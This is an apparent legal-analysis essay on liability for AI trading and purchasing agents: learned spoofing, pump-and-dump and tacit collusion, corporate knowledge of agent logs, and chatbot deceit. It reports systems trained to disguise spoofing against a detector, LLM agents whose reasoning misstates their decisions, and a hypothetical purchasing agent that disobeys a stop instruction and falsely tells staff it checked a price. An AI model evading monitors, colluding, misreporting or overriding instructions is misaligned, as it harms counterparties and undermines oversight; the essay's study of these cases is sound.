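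Byrd then used the detector during training to discourage the behaviour. The best version scored 0.043 and still made $21,871 a day, about a third of the spoofing profit but far more than the restricted version earned.

The dollar figures are weak evidence about real markets, where the victims would notice their losses and change their programs. Byrd had also given the system every action needed for spoofing, in a market where earlier tests had shown it to be profitable. Still, many real trading systems can place and cancel orders, and the experiment shows that a profit goal can be enough to produce spoofing when spoofing is profitable.

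*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a system that learned to spoof and to disguise this as market making. The result is less alarming than it sounds. As Byrd explains, Wang and Wellman had trained the system against a detector, so evading detection was part of its task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the disguise made the spoofing less effective. It also reports a 2022 experiment by Shearer and colleagues that is closer to the legal problem. Their system, trained only to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that others use to judge market conditions.

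Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a "pump and dump", in which a trader buys to push up the price and then sells. Their system traded over 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings. In their simulated market, large orders move the price less per unit than small ones. If buying one unit raises the price by a given amount, 20 such purchases raise it by 20 times that amount, but selling 20 units at once lowers it by only about 1.35 times that amount. A trader can therefore push the price up in small steps and then sell everything at once, though each trade also has a cost that grows with its size.

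The system's only inputs were its holdings, the time and the current price. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold at the last one. At a moderate level of volatility (random price movement), it made a small but statistically significant profit. A conventional method lost money, even though it used the correct formula for price movements and only had to estimate the numbers in it from 500 samples.

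This evidence has limits. No method made a statistically significant profit at the volatility Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's shares. The scoring formula also favoured buying at each step, and the rules forced a sale at the end, so the system had less to learn. When the researchers reversed a sign in the formula, the system learned to sell first. The simulation had no other traders whose losses they could measure, so they reported only the system's profit.

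### Collusion without an agreement

Systems can also learn to avoid competing with each other. Calvano and colleagues started much of this research in 2020, when their simulated pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applied the idea to financial markets.

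An invented example shows why traders might benefit from buying less. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Each share either buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys four, the price reaches $108 and each makes $16. If each buys only three, the price stops at $106 and each makes $18. But a trader who buys four while the other buys three makes $20, so both are tempted to cheat. Buying less also leaves the price further from the share's real value, which harms anyone who relies on the price.

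Dou and colleagues first built a theoretical model of informed traders in this sort of position, then replaced the traders with reinforcement-learning algorithms. Yang's workshop slides on the paper (2025) describe a trading game that the algorithms repeat indefinitely. The algorithms kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and the market became less efficient.

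Dou and colleagues found two causes. One was a price trigger. In the example, both traders would buy three shares as long as the price stayed near $106, but switch to four for a while if it went much higher, which would make cheating unprofitable. This works only when others do little random trading, since otherwise the price often jumps even though nobody has cheated. The other cause was a bias in how the systems learned. If a system tries buying four shares just as other people's orders push up the price, it records a poor result and may hardly ever try four again. If this happens to both systems, they keep buying three without any threat of punishment.

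Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair criticism of the word "collusion", particularly where the cause is a learning bias. But the lack of an agreement doesn't help people who trade at the distorted price. The more serious doubt is how well the results carry over to real markets, where traders use many different systems and change them often, and where new competitors can enter if the market is profitable.

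Newer experiments use agents built on language models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that pricing agents using GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. In another experiment, agents that chose how much to sell divided markets between them. When researchers used software to optimise the agents' instructions, prices stayed near what a monopolist would charge, and the strategy carried over to new markets.

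*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) examined markets in which buyers and sellers both post prices. According to the survey, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. So a firm that wants only profit may still affect how much its agents collude by how it words their instructions and whether it lets them talk to competitors' agents.

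An agent's written reasoning may be unreliable evidence of its intent. The survey also describes an experiment in which the most collusive model openly stated its intent to cooperate, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator who searched the logs for talk of cooperation could therefore miss some collusion, and could not assume that any such talk explained the prices.

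Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and few researchers have observed AI agents trading with each other in live ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding. A firm can see that its own agent charges a high price, but may not be able to tell whether its competitors' agents are helping to keep it high.

### A firm that asked only for profit

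Suppose a firm trains a system like Byrd's to trade futures, with profit as its only goal. The system learns to spoof, and nobody at the firm notices. Under the US anti-spoofing law, the firm has a strong defence, because no person intended to cancel the orders when the system placed them. Prosecutors would stretch intent too far if they argued that the firm intended to use whatever strategy was most profitable, since a company that pays its salespeople by results does not intend every fraud that one of them might commit.

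Recklessness fits these facts better, because it means ignoring a risk, and researchers have been publishing experiments on learned manipulation for years. A firm that lets a profit-seeking system place and cancel orders freely, and never compares what happens to its large and small orders, may eventually find it hard to claim that it was unaware of the danger. Byrd recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use detectors as evidence of good faith. If that became normal practice, a firm that refused to use one would be in a weaker position under Rule 180.1. A firm that used a reasonable detector but missed a new form of spoofing would probably have been careless at most.

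Now suppose that an analyst sends the head of trading a report on Friday. It shows that 40% of the system's small orders trade but only 0.1% of its large ones do, and that the system cancels the large orders as soon as the small ones on the other side have traded. The head of trading reads the report, sees how profitable the strategy is, and leaves the system running on Monday.

For the orders from Monday onwards, she is in nearly the same position as Coscia. He didn't write the code or decide on each order either, but he ran software that he knew would place large orders and withdraw them before they could trade. Although he had asked for that behaviour and she had only discovered it, the statute concerns intent when the order is placed, and by Monday she had chosen to keep using the strategy. Knowledge is not the same as intent, so a jury would still have to infer her purpose, which it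 could reasonably do if she understood how the strategy made money and could have switched it off. The *Quoine* majority similarly counted the knowledge of someone who discovers a mistake and lets the program continue.

She might say she thought the system was cancelling in response to market changes. An expert could test this by running a saved copy of the system, holding the market steady and varying only whether its small order had traded. If it still cancelled the large orders, her explanation would be wrong, though she might honestly have believed it. Her defence would then depend largely on the wording of the report. If the report set out the pattern as plainly as this one, she would be hard to believe. If it showed only rising profits and a high cancellation rate, she would have a better defence, since honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders.

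Thakkar's case should not reassure her much, because he sold a tool for a fixed fee and left the trading to Sarao, while she controls the system and her firm keeps the profits. Still, the case shows that jurors may want more than proof that a defendant had the relevant facts and enough expertise to understand them.

Noticing the pattern matters less for collusion. A manager may see that her agent and a competitor's both keep prices high, and decide to leave hers alone. Under US competition law, firms that charge similar prices without an agreement do not break the ban on price-fixing, so she may intend to benefit from the high prices without intending anything unlawful. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites a 2025 law-firm note in which a senior Justice Department official warned about autonomous algorithmic collusion, but a price-fixing case would still require proof of an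 agreement.

### What regulators have said

Regulators have mostly told firms that existing duties still apply. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, said in a statement on retail investment services that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. In December 2024 CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding regulated firms that they must follow the agency's rules when they use AI.

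In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also said that models could aid collusion or market manipulation without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

None of these statements lowers the standard of intent for spoofing in the United States. Managers can be responsible for an AI system's decisions without having intended its orders to mislead anyone. The CFTC can still use Rule 180.1 against a reckless firm, and European and British regulators can act when orders give misleading signals. A careful firm that runs the same software in London and Chicago might therefore face action only in London if the software learns to spoof.

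### Misleading signals and honest cancellations

The argument for a rule based on effect is that victims lose the same amount whether or not anybody planned the manipulation. In Byrd's simulation, the high-frequency programs would have done no better if a person had written the spoofing strategy. Like the programmer test, a rule that requires intent discourages firms from looking for problems, because a report like the one on Friday can make a lawful trading operation criminal. A rule based on effect gives a firm a reason to find the problem before the regulator does.

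The main danger, as Coscia's lawyers pointed out, is that honest traders cancel orders constantly. Suppose a market maker wants to sell 100 shares and doesn't know where a buyer will appear. She offers 100 on each of five exchanges, and when one order trades she cancels the other four. Anyone adding up the orders would have thought 500 shares were for sale. She was willing to trade on any one of the exchanges, so she is not spoofing under the American definition, but a regulator looking only at the effect could say that 400 of the shares were a false signal. The European defence might not protect her, because it requires an accepted market practice as well as a legitimate reason. If market makers responded by offering fewer shares or widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, ordinary investors would get worse prices.

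A sensible rule would therefore have to look at more than the cancellation rate. The market maker's orders are all the same size and on the same side, and she trades on whichever one a buyer takes first. Coscia's large orders were on the opposite side from the small ones he wanted to trade, and he cancelled the large orders once they had helped the small ones get filled. The EU's detailed rules list warning signs, such as orders that change the best available price and are removed before they trade, but do not treat these signs as proof of manipulation.

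Byrd's detector offers some hope that software could distinguish spoofing from honest trading. It used only two facts about each action, whether it was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. On about 522,000 test sequences, it wrongly flagged honest traders 36 times and missed one case of spoofing. But all the spoofing examples came from one hand-written program, and the simulated honest traders were much simpler than real market makers, so such a test is not enough to justify a heavy fine.

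The remedy could depend on what a regulator can prove. If a system repeatedly places large orders, withdraws them before they can trade, and profits from trades on the other side of the market, the regulator could order the firm to stop and to give up the profit without proving that anyone intended it. The firm should be able to defend itself by showing that its large orders were open to real trades, as the market maker's were. Fines would require at least recklessness, and prison would require intent. A firm that knew nothing would lose only the money it made by misleading people, while the head of trading who read the report and kept the system running could still be prosecuted.

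## When a company knows what its systems and staff know

The head of trading who read Friday's report knew about the spoofing, but her firm is a separate legal person with no mind of its own. To find that the firm knew, a court must apply a rule that counts her knowledge as the firm's. Judges developed such rules for companies in which people did the work. An AI agent can now do some of that work, and may record things that no employee sees.

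Suppose a catering company uses an AI agent to buy equipment. A supplier means to quote £12,000 each for 20 refrigerators, but its clerk types £1,200. The agent compares the quote with other suppliers' prices and writes in its log, "The supplier seems to have left a zero off the price." It then accepts the offer. The caterer owes £24,000 instead of £240,000, and none of its employees reads the log until the supplier complains a week later.

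A human buyer who wrote that note and then placed the order would lose the bargain, as the buyer of the hare skins did. The dispute is therefore about whether the caterer knew, when the contract formed, what was in its unread file.

### Directors, employees and the rule in Meridian

For much of the twentieth century, English judges held that a company knew what its "directing mind and will" knew, meaning its most senior people. According to Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London society of barristers, the phrase comes from a 1915 case about cargo lost when a badly maintained ship ran aground. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket escaped liability for a mispriced product under this test because the store manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's.

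In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, replaced the single test with a set of rules. Meridian was a Hong Kong investment company. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, joined a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company. They bought a 49% stake with money Meridian managed, and planned to repay it out of the target's own assets. New Zealand law required an investor to give notice once it knew it had a substantial shareholding. Meridian gave none, and argued that it hadn't known because its board and managing director were unaware of the purchase.

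Lord Hoffmann began with the rules in a company's constitution and in company law, such as the rule that a board's decision is the company's decision. The ordinary law of agency adds the acts of people the company has authorised. These rules are usually enough, but if they would defeat the purpose of a particular statute, the court must work out whose knowledge the statute was meant to cover. In this case it was the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority, so Meridian knew what Koo knew, whether or not he was senior enough to be its directing mind. Otherwise a company could have kept its shareholdings secret as long as its board paid no attention to them.

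The approach treats corporate knowledge as a product of legal rules. In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that apply to it. A company might therefore know a fact for the purposes of one law but not another.

*Meridian* comes close to covering the case of the missing zero. Koo's knowledge counted because he did the deal, as the caterer's AI agent did here. But the rules in *Meridian* attribute the acts and knowledge of people, and its special rule came from the wording and purpose of a statute, whereas the law of mistake is made by judges. A court could still extend the reasoning so that a buyer could not avoid knowing things by leaving its purchases to software. That would be new, and the judge would have to explain why information in a program should count as knowledge.

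### Adding together what several employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a law that required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, one customer handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. So if a teller knew about the withdrawals and a colleague knew that the law required a report, the bank knew both.

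The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers of helping the bank break the law. The appeal judges upheld the convictions, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff, so the bank could not plead ignorance merely because no individual knew all the facts.

Other courts have been more cautious. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant reports that critics call this kind of addition unprincipled, and she contrasts the American case with two others. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank at Zeebrugge, an English court refused to combine different people's faults to build a manslaughter case against the ferry company. In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), an Australian appeal court refused to combine what two employees knew to find that the bank had behaved unconscionably,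 when neither employee had behaved badly.

The objection is stronger for guilt than for factual knowledge. A bank can reasonably be said to have known both the size of a withdrawal and the reporting limit, since it could have arranged for one employee to tell another. It is harder to justify calling a company dishonest when both employees were honest.

Adding up employees' knowledge doesn't help the refrigerator supplier, because no employee knew anything about the order. But suppose that before the AI agent accepted the quote, a finance clerk saw that the agent was about to spend £24,000 on 20 refrigerators, and a kitchen manager knew that such refrigerators cost about £12,000 each. Together they had the facts that suggested an error, but neither concluded that there was one. With the log, by contrast, the software recorded that conclusion and no person knew the facts.

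### Nobody reads the log

Under the programmer test from *Quoine*, the court would consider what the programmer and the people running the software knew before the contract formed. Suppose the caterer's purchasing manager told the AI agent to find the lowest price for refrigerators of a certain size, and neither she nor the developer had thought about suppliers' typing errors. The caterer therefore did not know of the mistake and keeps the refrigerators at a tenth of the intended price.

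The result would be different if the manager had told the AI agent to look for quotes with pricing errors and accept them before the supplier noticed, or if she had read the log entry before the agent accepted the quote and had let the purchase go ahead. Reading it a week later makes no difference, just as Boonen's email the next morning did not affect B2C2's contracts. So the log entry counts only if a person reads it before the agent accepts the offer, and the agent may accept within a second of writing it.

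Wilful blindness might fill part of this gap. Suppose that during a trial of the software, a consultant told the purchasing manager that the AI agent had detected pricing errors in four suppliers' quotes and accepted all four. The manager asked him to switch off the alerts and stop sending her the logs. She did not know about the refrigerators, but she suspected that the software was taking advantage of this type of mistake and chose not to find out more. The *Quoine* majority held that knowing of a type of mistake can be enough, so a court could reasonably treat the caterer as having actual knowledge.

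The supplier would have a much weaker case if nobody had warned her and the logs ran to 3,000 pages a week. Not reading them would be careless at most, and carelessness, unlike avoiding an unpleasant truth, is not enough to treat her as knowing what they contained.

According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a company can also break the reporting law wilfully through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. Because this indifference is that of the organisation as a whole, the idea could apply where nobody had the job of checking what an AI agent was doing. But the bank had a statutory duty to report withdrawals, and the caterer has no similar duty to look for its suppliers' errors.

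### Should an AI agent be a legal agent?

A human buyer is the company's legal agent, so the law imputes her knowledge to the company. In *Digilandmall*, the court imputed a man's knowledge to his sleeping brother, for whom he had ordered printers. If the caterer's AI agent were also a legal agent, the law would treat the caterer as knowing that the zero was missing, and the sale would be void even though no employee had opened the log.

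Under the orthodox American view, software cannot be a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American summary of agency law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that the Restatement's definition of agency requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. The agent then owes a duty of loyalty. An agent who spends $150 when the principal allowed only $100 may have to pay the difference. Software cannot consent in this sense, owes no duties and has no money.

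Some scholars want to move closer to agency law. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) quote the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's call to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense". They also cite the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law should treat AI agents as risky agents without intentions. But Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly. They would use it as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as disloyalty or exceeding one's authority. They argue that software interfaces can restrict an AI agent more reliably than the threat of punishment restricts a person, and they want developers to train models to value loyalty.

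This is sensible advice for the caterer, which could stop its AI agent from accepting any quote that looks mistaken. It does not settle who should get the £216,000 if the caterer failed to do so. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and that it may be difficult to hold their users vicariously liable, meaning liable for a wrong someone else committed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce likewise thinks vicarious liability does not apply to AI. But imputing the agent's knowledge to the caterer is a narrower step. The supplier claims only that the caterer should not keep a bargain that its own agent had identified as a mistake, not that the agent committed a wrong for which the caterer must pay.

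A court could therefore apply imputation without applying the rest of agency law. Consent and loyalty matter between an agent and its principal because they determine what each owes the other. The supplier is outside that relationship. The important facts for the supplier are that the caterer chose the buyer, gave it authority and benefited from the deal, and these are also true when the buyer is an AI agent.

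The main difficulty is deciding how much of the software's data counts as the company's knowledge. A human buyer notices and remembers a limited amount, whereas the caterer's system may hold millions of old invoices. If the law treated the company as knowing everything in its files, the company would have actual, not just constructive, knowledge of almost every error that a careful search could reveal. American agency law has a useful limit, since it generally imputes only facts material to the agent's duties. A court could go further and count only information the software used in making the decision, such as the price comparison it ran before accepting the quote.

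The log also needs to be read with care, since an AI agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. If the agent wrote "possible pricing error" beside a third of all quotes, the warning would be too weak to count as knowledge. But false alarms would usually do no harm. If the supplier had deliberately cut the price to clear its warehouse, for example, there would be no mistake, and the sale would stand whatever the agent wrote.

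### When the software works against the company

Under the adverse-interest exception, a court does not impute a human agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent was acting against the principal's interests. For example, an accountant who steals from her employer won't report the theft, and it would be odd for her to defend herself by saying that the company knew about it.

The exception is much weaker when an outsider is involved. The *Restatement* confines it to agents who act solely for their own purposes or somebody else's. Even then, it imputes their knowledge to the principal when needed to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith, or when the principal knowingly keeps the benefit. In *Meridian*, the Privy Council counted Koo's knowledge as the company's even though he had wanted to hide the purchase from it. Lim, in *Attribution and the Fraud Exception*,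 describes a Hong Kong case in which fraudulent directors exaggerated a company's profits, so it paid too much tax. When the company later became insolvent and sought a refund, the court attributed the directors' fraud to it and refused. Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, argues that whether a principal would have authorised an agent to act against its interests is the wrong question in contract cases, since no principal would.

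The exception would not help the caterer in the original example, because the AI agent got it a bargain. Suppose instead that the caterer had told the agent to stop and ask whenever a price looked wrong. The agent had learned in training to complete as many purchases as possible, so it falsely told the purchasing manager that it had checked the price with the supplier, and bought the refrigerators. It disobeyed the caterer and misled its staff, but the caterer still has the refrigerators, and the supplier did nothing wrong. If courts imputed the software's knowledge at all, the agent's misconduct would be a poor reason to make an exception. The instruction would matter more if a prosecutor accused the caterer of intending to exploit suppliers, because it shows that the caterer had tried to prevent that.

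The exception works better in a dispute between the caterer and the business that provides the software. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450, because the platform that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. If the log recorded the cheaper offer and the caterer sued the platform for the difference, the platform should not be able to reply that the caterer knew about the offer through its own software. Like the thieving accountant, the platform would be relying on the disloyalty that the caterer was complaining about.

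### Bant's systems intentionality

All these approaches depend on finding a mind or a substitute for one. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) proposes looking at the company's systems instead. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company's state of mind appears in the practices it adopts and keeps, whatever its individual managers were thinking.

Bant explains this with a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake and must know the main steps, and an observer can tell this without reading the cook's mind. This holds even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, the first time might be a mistake. After the cook has served pancakes to customers for a month, it is fair to conclude that the cook intended to make them.

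A company's systems show what it is trying to achieve, and Bant argues that the company must know the critical features of a system that works as designed. If the company says a result was an accident, it has to prove it. The court considers what the system does and what it leaves out, and how the company reacts to complaints. Bant regards software as a tool, not an agent, but its default settings can still reveal the company's choices.

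The theory gained support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. Recruiters working on commission had enrolled people who were unsuitable or did not understand what they were signing. The college had two safeguards against this, and about half of those who enrolled withdrew before the college could claim their fees. It then removed the safeguards, and its earnings rose sharply.

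All seven judges held that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of a consumer protection statute. They also held that Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer and for a time the college's acting chief executive, was knowingly involved. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that the regulator did not have to prove that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

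The judges did not all adopt Bant's theory. Justice Gordon cited it and wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Bant says two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, arguably endorsed Gordon's reasoning. Justice Edelman separately reached a similar but narrower view. He referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company, and said the actions of "automated processes" could be the company's if they arose from such a system. Bant objects that if formal approval were essential, companies could disown bad practices that their managers had never officially adopted.

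*Productivity Partners* is an imperfect precedent for a case in which nobody read the system's log. It concerned a statutory ban on unconscionable conduct, not whether a company knew of one supplier's mistake, and the managers knew of the risk that the safeguards had addressed. An earlier Australian case that Bant discusses is closer. Empower, a training company, used poorly trained recruiters who worked on commission and offered people free laptops to enrol. The regulator did not allege that any manager knew of a particular recruiter's misconduct, but Justice Gleeson still held that the system was unconscionable and reflected "a callous indifference" to consumer protection.

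More recent sources suggest that the theory is spreading. According to the University of Western Australia's note on *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), a judge in Victoria approved it as a way to prove a public body's state of mind in a claim for abuse of office. Cheong argues in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that English courts have begun to reason similarly, without saying so, in cases about parent companies' duties.

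Under Bant's theory, the court would look beyond one log entry in the caterer's case. Suppose the AI agent had accepted 40 apparent pricing errors in six months. The caterer received a weekly chart of how much the software was saving, but had arranged for nobody to see its warnings about suppliers' mistakes. Another college in Bant's article similarly counted the students each recruiter brought in and dismissed recruiters who brought too few, but paid much less attention to how they recruited. Because the caterer's system detected errors, accepted the quotes anyway and reported only the savings, a court could reasonably infer that the caterer knew it was profiting from other people's mistakes.

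If the refrigerators were the first such purchase, the inference would be weaker. The caterer might show that the software was supposed to pause, and that an update had broken that function. If it repaired the fault and offered to return the refrigerators, its reaction would support its explanation. But even this evidence would concern how its system generally worked, and Bant's theory is much better at showing that a company knew of a practice than that it knew of a particular fact. To undo this sale, a court would still have to infer that the caterer knew this price was an error from the fact that it keeps a system that exploits pricing errors. The *Quoine* majority's willingness to look at types of mistake would help the court make that inference.

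A trained system may learn to exploit pricing errors without the caterer's staff or the developer ever having chosen that, which complicates Bant's claim that "code has no autonomy in decision-making". A recipe shows the cook's intention because the cook chose it. For a trained system, what the company did after the behaviour appeared is more convincing evidence of intention. By the fortieth order, the caterer had kept the system and its profits for six months, whereas after the first it had only bought software that did something unexpected.

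### What each approach encourages companies to do

A rule about when a company counts as knowing something also affects what companies try to find out. The choice of rule matters most for logs, which could help a company correct its software but could also help a supplier win in court against it.

| Approach | Did the caterer know if nobody read the log? | What if it had kept no log? |
|---|---|---|
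| Programmer test | No, unless someone had planned to exploit such errors | The result is the same |
| Adding up employees' knowledge | No, because no employee knew of the order | The result is the same |
| Wilful blindness | Only if someone suspected the problem and avoided looking | Abolishing the log because of a suspicion would count against it |
| Imputation from the software | Yes | The supplier may be unable to prove what the software detected |
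| Systems intentionality | Perhaps, if the system regularly accepted apparent errors | The absence of a log is evidence about the system |

The programmer test discourages companies from reading logs. A purchasing manager who checks them every hour may learn of a supplier's mistake in time for her knowledge to count, while one who checks them once a year almost certainly won't. Adding up employees' knowledge has a similar effect, because every employee who learns something adds to what the company knows. Bant similarly complains that rules that depend on finding one responsible person encourage companies to keep information in separate departments. During an Australian inquiry into banks and other financial firms that had charged customers for services they never received, often through automated deductions, a succession of executives said they had personally been unaware of the problem.

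The doctrine of wilful blindness deters only people who are already suspicious. It therefore gives managers a reason to avoid becoming suspicious, perhaps by asking for reports that show only savings.

Imputation removes the reward for leaving a log unread. The caterer will be treated as knowing what the AI agent detected, so it may as well have the software pause when it finds an error, or have somebody check. But imputation also creates the strongest incentive to keep no logs. The supplier has to prove what the software had detected, and without a log it may have only the price as evidence. The caterer could also instruct the AI agent never to record suspected supplier errors, or buy a product that doesn't record them.

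Courts could reduce this incentive by attributing to the company what its software processed, not only what it wrote. If the AI agent had compared the £1,200 quote with five others at about £12,000, an expert might be able to rerun a saved copy and show that it treated low prices differently when they looked like errors. If the caterer had deliberately deleted the records needed for this test, the court could presume that they would have helped the supplier. That presumption should not apply to a small firm whose software deletes its logs after a week by default, unless the firm already had reason to expect a dispute.

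Bant's approach is the hardest to evade in this way, because a company's decision not to keep or read a log is itself part of its system. A company also benefits from finding problems, since correcting them is evidence that it did not intend them. But the approach leaves unclear how many bad purchases make a practice, and how much a caterer with 12 employees must do to supervise software it bought from somebody else. A large company may be able to afford a daily review of its AI agents' logs, but a court should not treat a small one as dishonest for lacking a compliance department.

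In the case of the missing zero, imputing to the caterer only the information its software used would give the fairest result. The caterer would return the refrigerators and get its £24,000 back, and the court wouldn't have to call anybody dishonest. Systems intentionality is better suited to a regulator's case about a repeated practice, where there is more evidence and the company can show how it responded. Either rule would give the caterer a reason to have its AI agent ask the supplier, before accepting, whether the price was meant to be £1,200 or £12,000.

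## What deployers answer for when an AI agent deceives or does harm

The caterer's AI agent took advantage of a supplier's error, but an AI agent can also cause an error by telling somebody something false. Suppose a company that installs heat pumps uses an AI agent to chat with customers on its website. A developer trained the underlying model, and the installer, as deployer, told the agent to make as many sales as it could. A customer asks whether a £9,000 pump will work with her old radiators. The agent has the installer's product sheet on file, which rules this out, but it tells her that the pump will work. She buys it and then has to spend £4,000 on new radiators. Nobody at the installer saw the conversation.

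If a salesman had knowingly told her this, she could have sued him for deceit, and his employer would have been vicariously liable. A claimant in deceit can recover all the loss that flows directly from the lie, even loss that nobody could have foreseen, and a company cannot use its contract terms to escape liability for its own fraud. But *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) points out that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, and here no human chose the words.

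### Who commits deceit when software writes the lie

A customer who sues for deceit must prove that the defendant made a false statement without believing it and intended her to rely on it, and that she suffered loss because she relied on it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these requirements to chatbots in its Legal Statement of 7 July 2026. According to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, a team of barristers wrote the statement, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England, chairs the taskforce. The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

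The statement covers only unintended harm and, as Whittaker notes, excludes the formation of contracts by AI, so it does not revisit *Quoine*. It does not cover a fraudster who orders an AI agent to lie, but that case is easy because the agent is just a new means of sending a false message. The installer's case is harder because nobody ordered a lie.

The first difficulty is whether the deployer made the statement at all. No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The taskforce thinks a business may be responsible if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it. Slaughter and May explain that a business may represent that it has authorised everything on its website, including chatbots, and that a court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. A&O Shearman's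 *AI liability* reports that the developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users.

The customer must also show what somebody at the installer believed. According to Slaughter and May's summary of the taskforce's view, a person is liable only if they knew enough about the representation's parameters and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about its truth. The word "parameters" helps the customer because she does not have to find an employee who read the message. A&O Shearman say humans must be sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment, but need not review each output. A sales director who knows that many customers' radiators are unsuitable, but tells the agent to reassure everybody about them, could therefore commit deceit against customers she has never heard of.

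The taskforce's wording, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is stricter than that summary could suggest. The developer or user must have intended the false output, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must also have "intended that someone would believe it to be true". Some intention is therefore required even in cases of recklessness, as in the ordinary law for human liars. The installer clearly meant customers to believe what its agent told them, so its liability depends on whether anyone was reckless.

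A literal reading of the older cases would make fraud too easy to prove. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if its maker has no belief in its truth. The installer's staff had no belief about a message they had never seen, so on this reading every business whose chatbot made something up would be guilty of fraud. A court is unlikely to accept that. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent honestly told a buyer that a bungalow was in good condition. The owner knew it was not, but did not know what the agent had said. Neither man had acted fraudulently, and the Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the agent's words with the owner's knowledge. The result would have been different if the owner had deliberately kept the agent ignorant. The modern equivalent is a director who arranges for nobody to find out what the software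 tells customers.

Treating the installer as knowing the contents of the product sheet in the agent's files would also supply the missing knowledge, but a finding of fraud is much more serious than an order to return refrigerators.

The customer can easily prove reliance because she asked a question and acted on the answer. Reliance would be harder to prove if she had sent an AI agent to shop for her. *SKAT v Solo Capital*, a claim by the Danish tax authority, raised the question of what it takes to deceive an automated system. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) concludes from the case that a business must be able to explain its system's design and prove that the system relied on the particular fact being true. A shopping agent that compared only prices would not have relied on anything the seller told it about radiators, even if the false answer was in its records.

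The shopper would not have read the false statement herself either. In *Henshaw J Talk to Newcastle Business & Property Courts Forum*, the High Court judge Henshaw (2026) recounts that English judges had suggested since 2010 that a claimant must have been consciously aware of the representation. In November 2025, the Privy Council held in *Credit Suisse Life v Ivanishvili* that awareness is not a legal requirement (Quinn Emanuel, *A new dawn for banking misrepresentation claims under English law*). That removes one obstacle for people who buy through software, though they must still prove that the falsehood caused the purchase.

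### Claims that do not require intent

The customer can avoid most of these problems by choosing a different claim. The best-known example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a funeral, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on another page of its website. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him.

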